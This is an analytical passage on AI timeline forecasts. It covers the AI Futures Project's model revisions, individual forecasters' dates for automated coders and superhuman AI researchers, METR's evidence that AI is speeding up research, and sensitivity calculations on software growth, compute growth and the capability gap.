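The AI Futures Project explained why its new model gave later dates than the one behind the AI 2027 scenario. With median settings, the forecast for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project divides the five years roughly like this:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI that helps with research | 2 years |
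| Compute for experiments included as an input | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| New settings, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

Three of the five years came from changes to how the model translates research into better software. Some of these changes corrected mistakes. The old model had left out diminishing returns, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. New evidence about AI had less effect than these changes to the model.

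The dates also depend on the shape of the time-horizon trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. With a steady doubling time and his other settings unchanged, his date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. Shortening the doubling time to about four months, the pace of recent models, brought it back to 2030. All of these dates rely on assumptions about how much better AI must become and how to extrapolate the trend on one benchmark.

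The forecasters also add their own judgement. Eli Lifland moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of data. His 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085. The AI Futures Project attributes much of the difference between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's coding forecasts to their intuitions about how quickly coding agents are improving. For the stage after the automated coder, they disagree mainly about how fast AI gains research taste.

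By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The main reason was faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

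In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simplified version, the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo assumed an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

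Raising the requirement to 32, the median in the full model, delays that date by less than four months, so the choice of requirement is much less of a problem here than with time horizons. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, delays it by almost two years. The method therefore needs a reliable measurement of how much AI helps today, but most available figures come from surveys of its users.

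Forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and uplift gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose all the settings, so the agreement is only limited reassurance. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model's results were too confident, and put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60% rather than the model's 70%.

### The forecasts of November 2026

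The largest recent change followed a METR investigation of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the investigation, which found that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The investigators observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

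METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used this figure to revise their forecasts. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Several methods contributed:

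| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much research speeds up per point on Epoch AI's benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Trend in self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |

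All of these methods except the trend in research taste clearly use either METR's study of Anthropic or information from Anthropic itself, so they could all be wrong if Anthropic is unusual. The first row also shows that the evidence fitted the model badly. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. Selecting the few simulations that match the evidence can correct the date while leaving the model's underlying fault in place.

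Cotra, who now works at METR, has also found recent progress faster than expected. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon for software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that a model released soon afterwards had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from five, though the uncertainty interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In November, she calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

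Other forecasters changed their views less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who had stressed the lack of continual learning, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Going from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that excels at nearly everything may need data from other fields that AI companies cannot collect quickly.

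Tadepalli also considers growth in compute for experiments a likely cause of the acceleration. If so, hardware growth caused part of it, and a slowdown in chip supply would slow the research too.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of research without running into a shortage of compute. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments, but that compute could still run short later and much of the progress may come from scale-dependent algorithms. He therefore shortened his timeline to fully automated AI research considerably but raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately.

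### Testing the claim that algorithms dominate

A simple calculation shows which unknowns move the dates most. Six years of 10.7-fold annual growth since 2020 would have covered about six of Alexander's twelve orders of magnitude, leaving six. Epoch AI's 80% interval for annual growth in software efficiency is 2-fold to 50-fold. For training compute, a narrower range of 3-fold to 5-fold a year is reasonable while current investment continues.

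| What varies | What stays fixed | Years to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Software growth, 2-fold to 50-fold a year | Compute 4-fold, gap of 6 orders | 6.6 to 2.6 |
| Compute growth, 3-fold to 5-fold a year | Software 10-fold, gap of 6 orders | 4.1 to 3.5 |
| Gap, 3 to 12 orders of magnitude | Compute 4-fold, software 10-fold | 1.9 to 7.5 |

Uncertainty about software growth spreads the dates over four years, while uncertainty about compute growth spreads them over about six months, so the claim that algorithms matter more than hardware is correct for these ranges. But uncertainty about the gap spreads the dates over more than five and a half years, so it matters at least as much as the rate of software progress.

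If all three ranges are equally likely to contain the true value and their errors are independent, squaring the logarithm of the ratio between the longest and shortest wait in each row attributes roughly 68% of the uncertainty to the gap, 31% to software growth and less than 1% to compute growth. The ranges are not equally well supported, because the one for software comes from a review of published estimates, while the one for the gap is a judgement. Narrowing the gap's range to between 4 and 9 orders of magnitude would reduce its share to about 42%.

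Another reason compute looks unimportant is that the calculation assumes steady investment. If compute growth fell to 1.5-fold a year while software continued to improve 10-fold a year, the wait would be 5.1 years instead of 3.7. But software would probably slow down too. With the r of 2 calculated earlier from OpenAI's inputs, slowing the growth of OpenAI's compute from 3.7-fold to 1.5-fold a year would eventually reduce software growth from 10-fold to about 3-fold a year. At those lower rates, the wait would be 9.2 years.

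A large drop in investment can therefore matter more than the whole range of software growth in the table. The narrow range for compute suits the next year or two, but the range should be wider after about 2028.

### Is the gap a question about algorithms?

Algorithms account for nearly all the uncertainty in the table if the size of the gap counts as uncertainty about algorithms, and about a third if it doesn't. The gap combines several questions, only some of which concern algorithms.

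The forecast date depends partly on how much of the original gap developers have already closed. At the rates Crox used, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in 2020 has shrunk to about 5.8. If compute grew 5-fold and software 10-fold a year, only 1.8 orders remain. If software instead grew 50-fold a year, developers would have closed the whole gap in 2025. AGI did not arrive then, so either software improved more slowly or the gap was larger than twelve orders. Past software progress affects both the size of the remaining gap and how fast it closes, so the two are not independent.

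Forecasts also depend on what counts as success. In December 2025 Kokotajlo was unsure whether an automated coder would need a time horizon of one month or a hundred years. The difference is about ten doublings, or 3.4 years if the time horizon doubles every four months. Knowing every future algorithm would not settle how well a benchmark represents a software engineer's job. Better measurement can reduce this uncertainty. Coding uplift does so by directly tracking how much engineers benefit.

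Effective compute may also be too simple a measure. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August that capability is increasingly hard to describe with a single training compute figure. Two systems with the same effective compute can differ in memory, reliability or research taste. A forecaster therefore has to decide which ability current systems still need for AGI before estimating how far they are from it.

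A range of 3 to 12 orders of magnitude leaves out the possibility that existing methods can't reach AGI at all, which is entirely a question about algorithms. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI needs one new idea, which researchers find at a rate of 15% per year and which needs no further scaling once found. If AGI doesn't need a new idea, suppose a six-order gap closes in 3.7 years.

The median wait in this example is still 3.7 years, because there is a 50% chance that no new idea is needed and a further 21% chance that one is needed but researchers find it while compute and software are still growing towards the requirement. But there is now a 5% chance of waiting more than 15 years, and a forecaster who reports only a median date would hide this longer tail.
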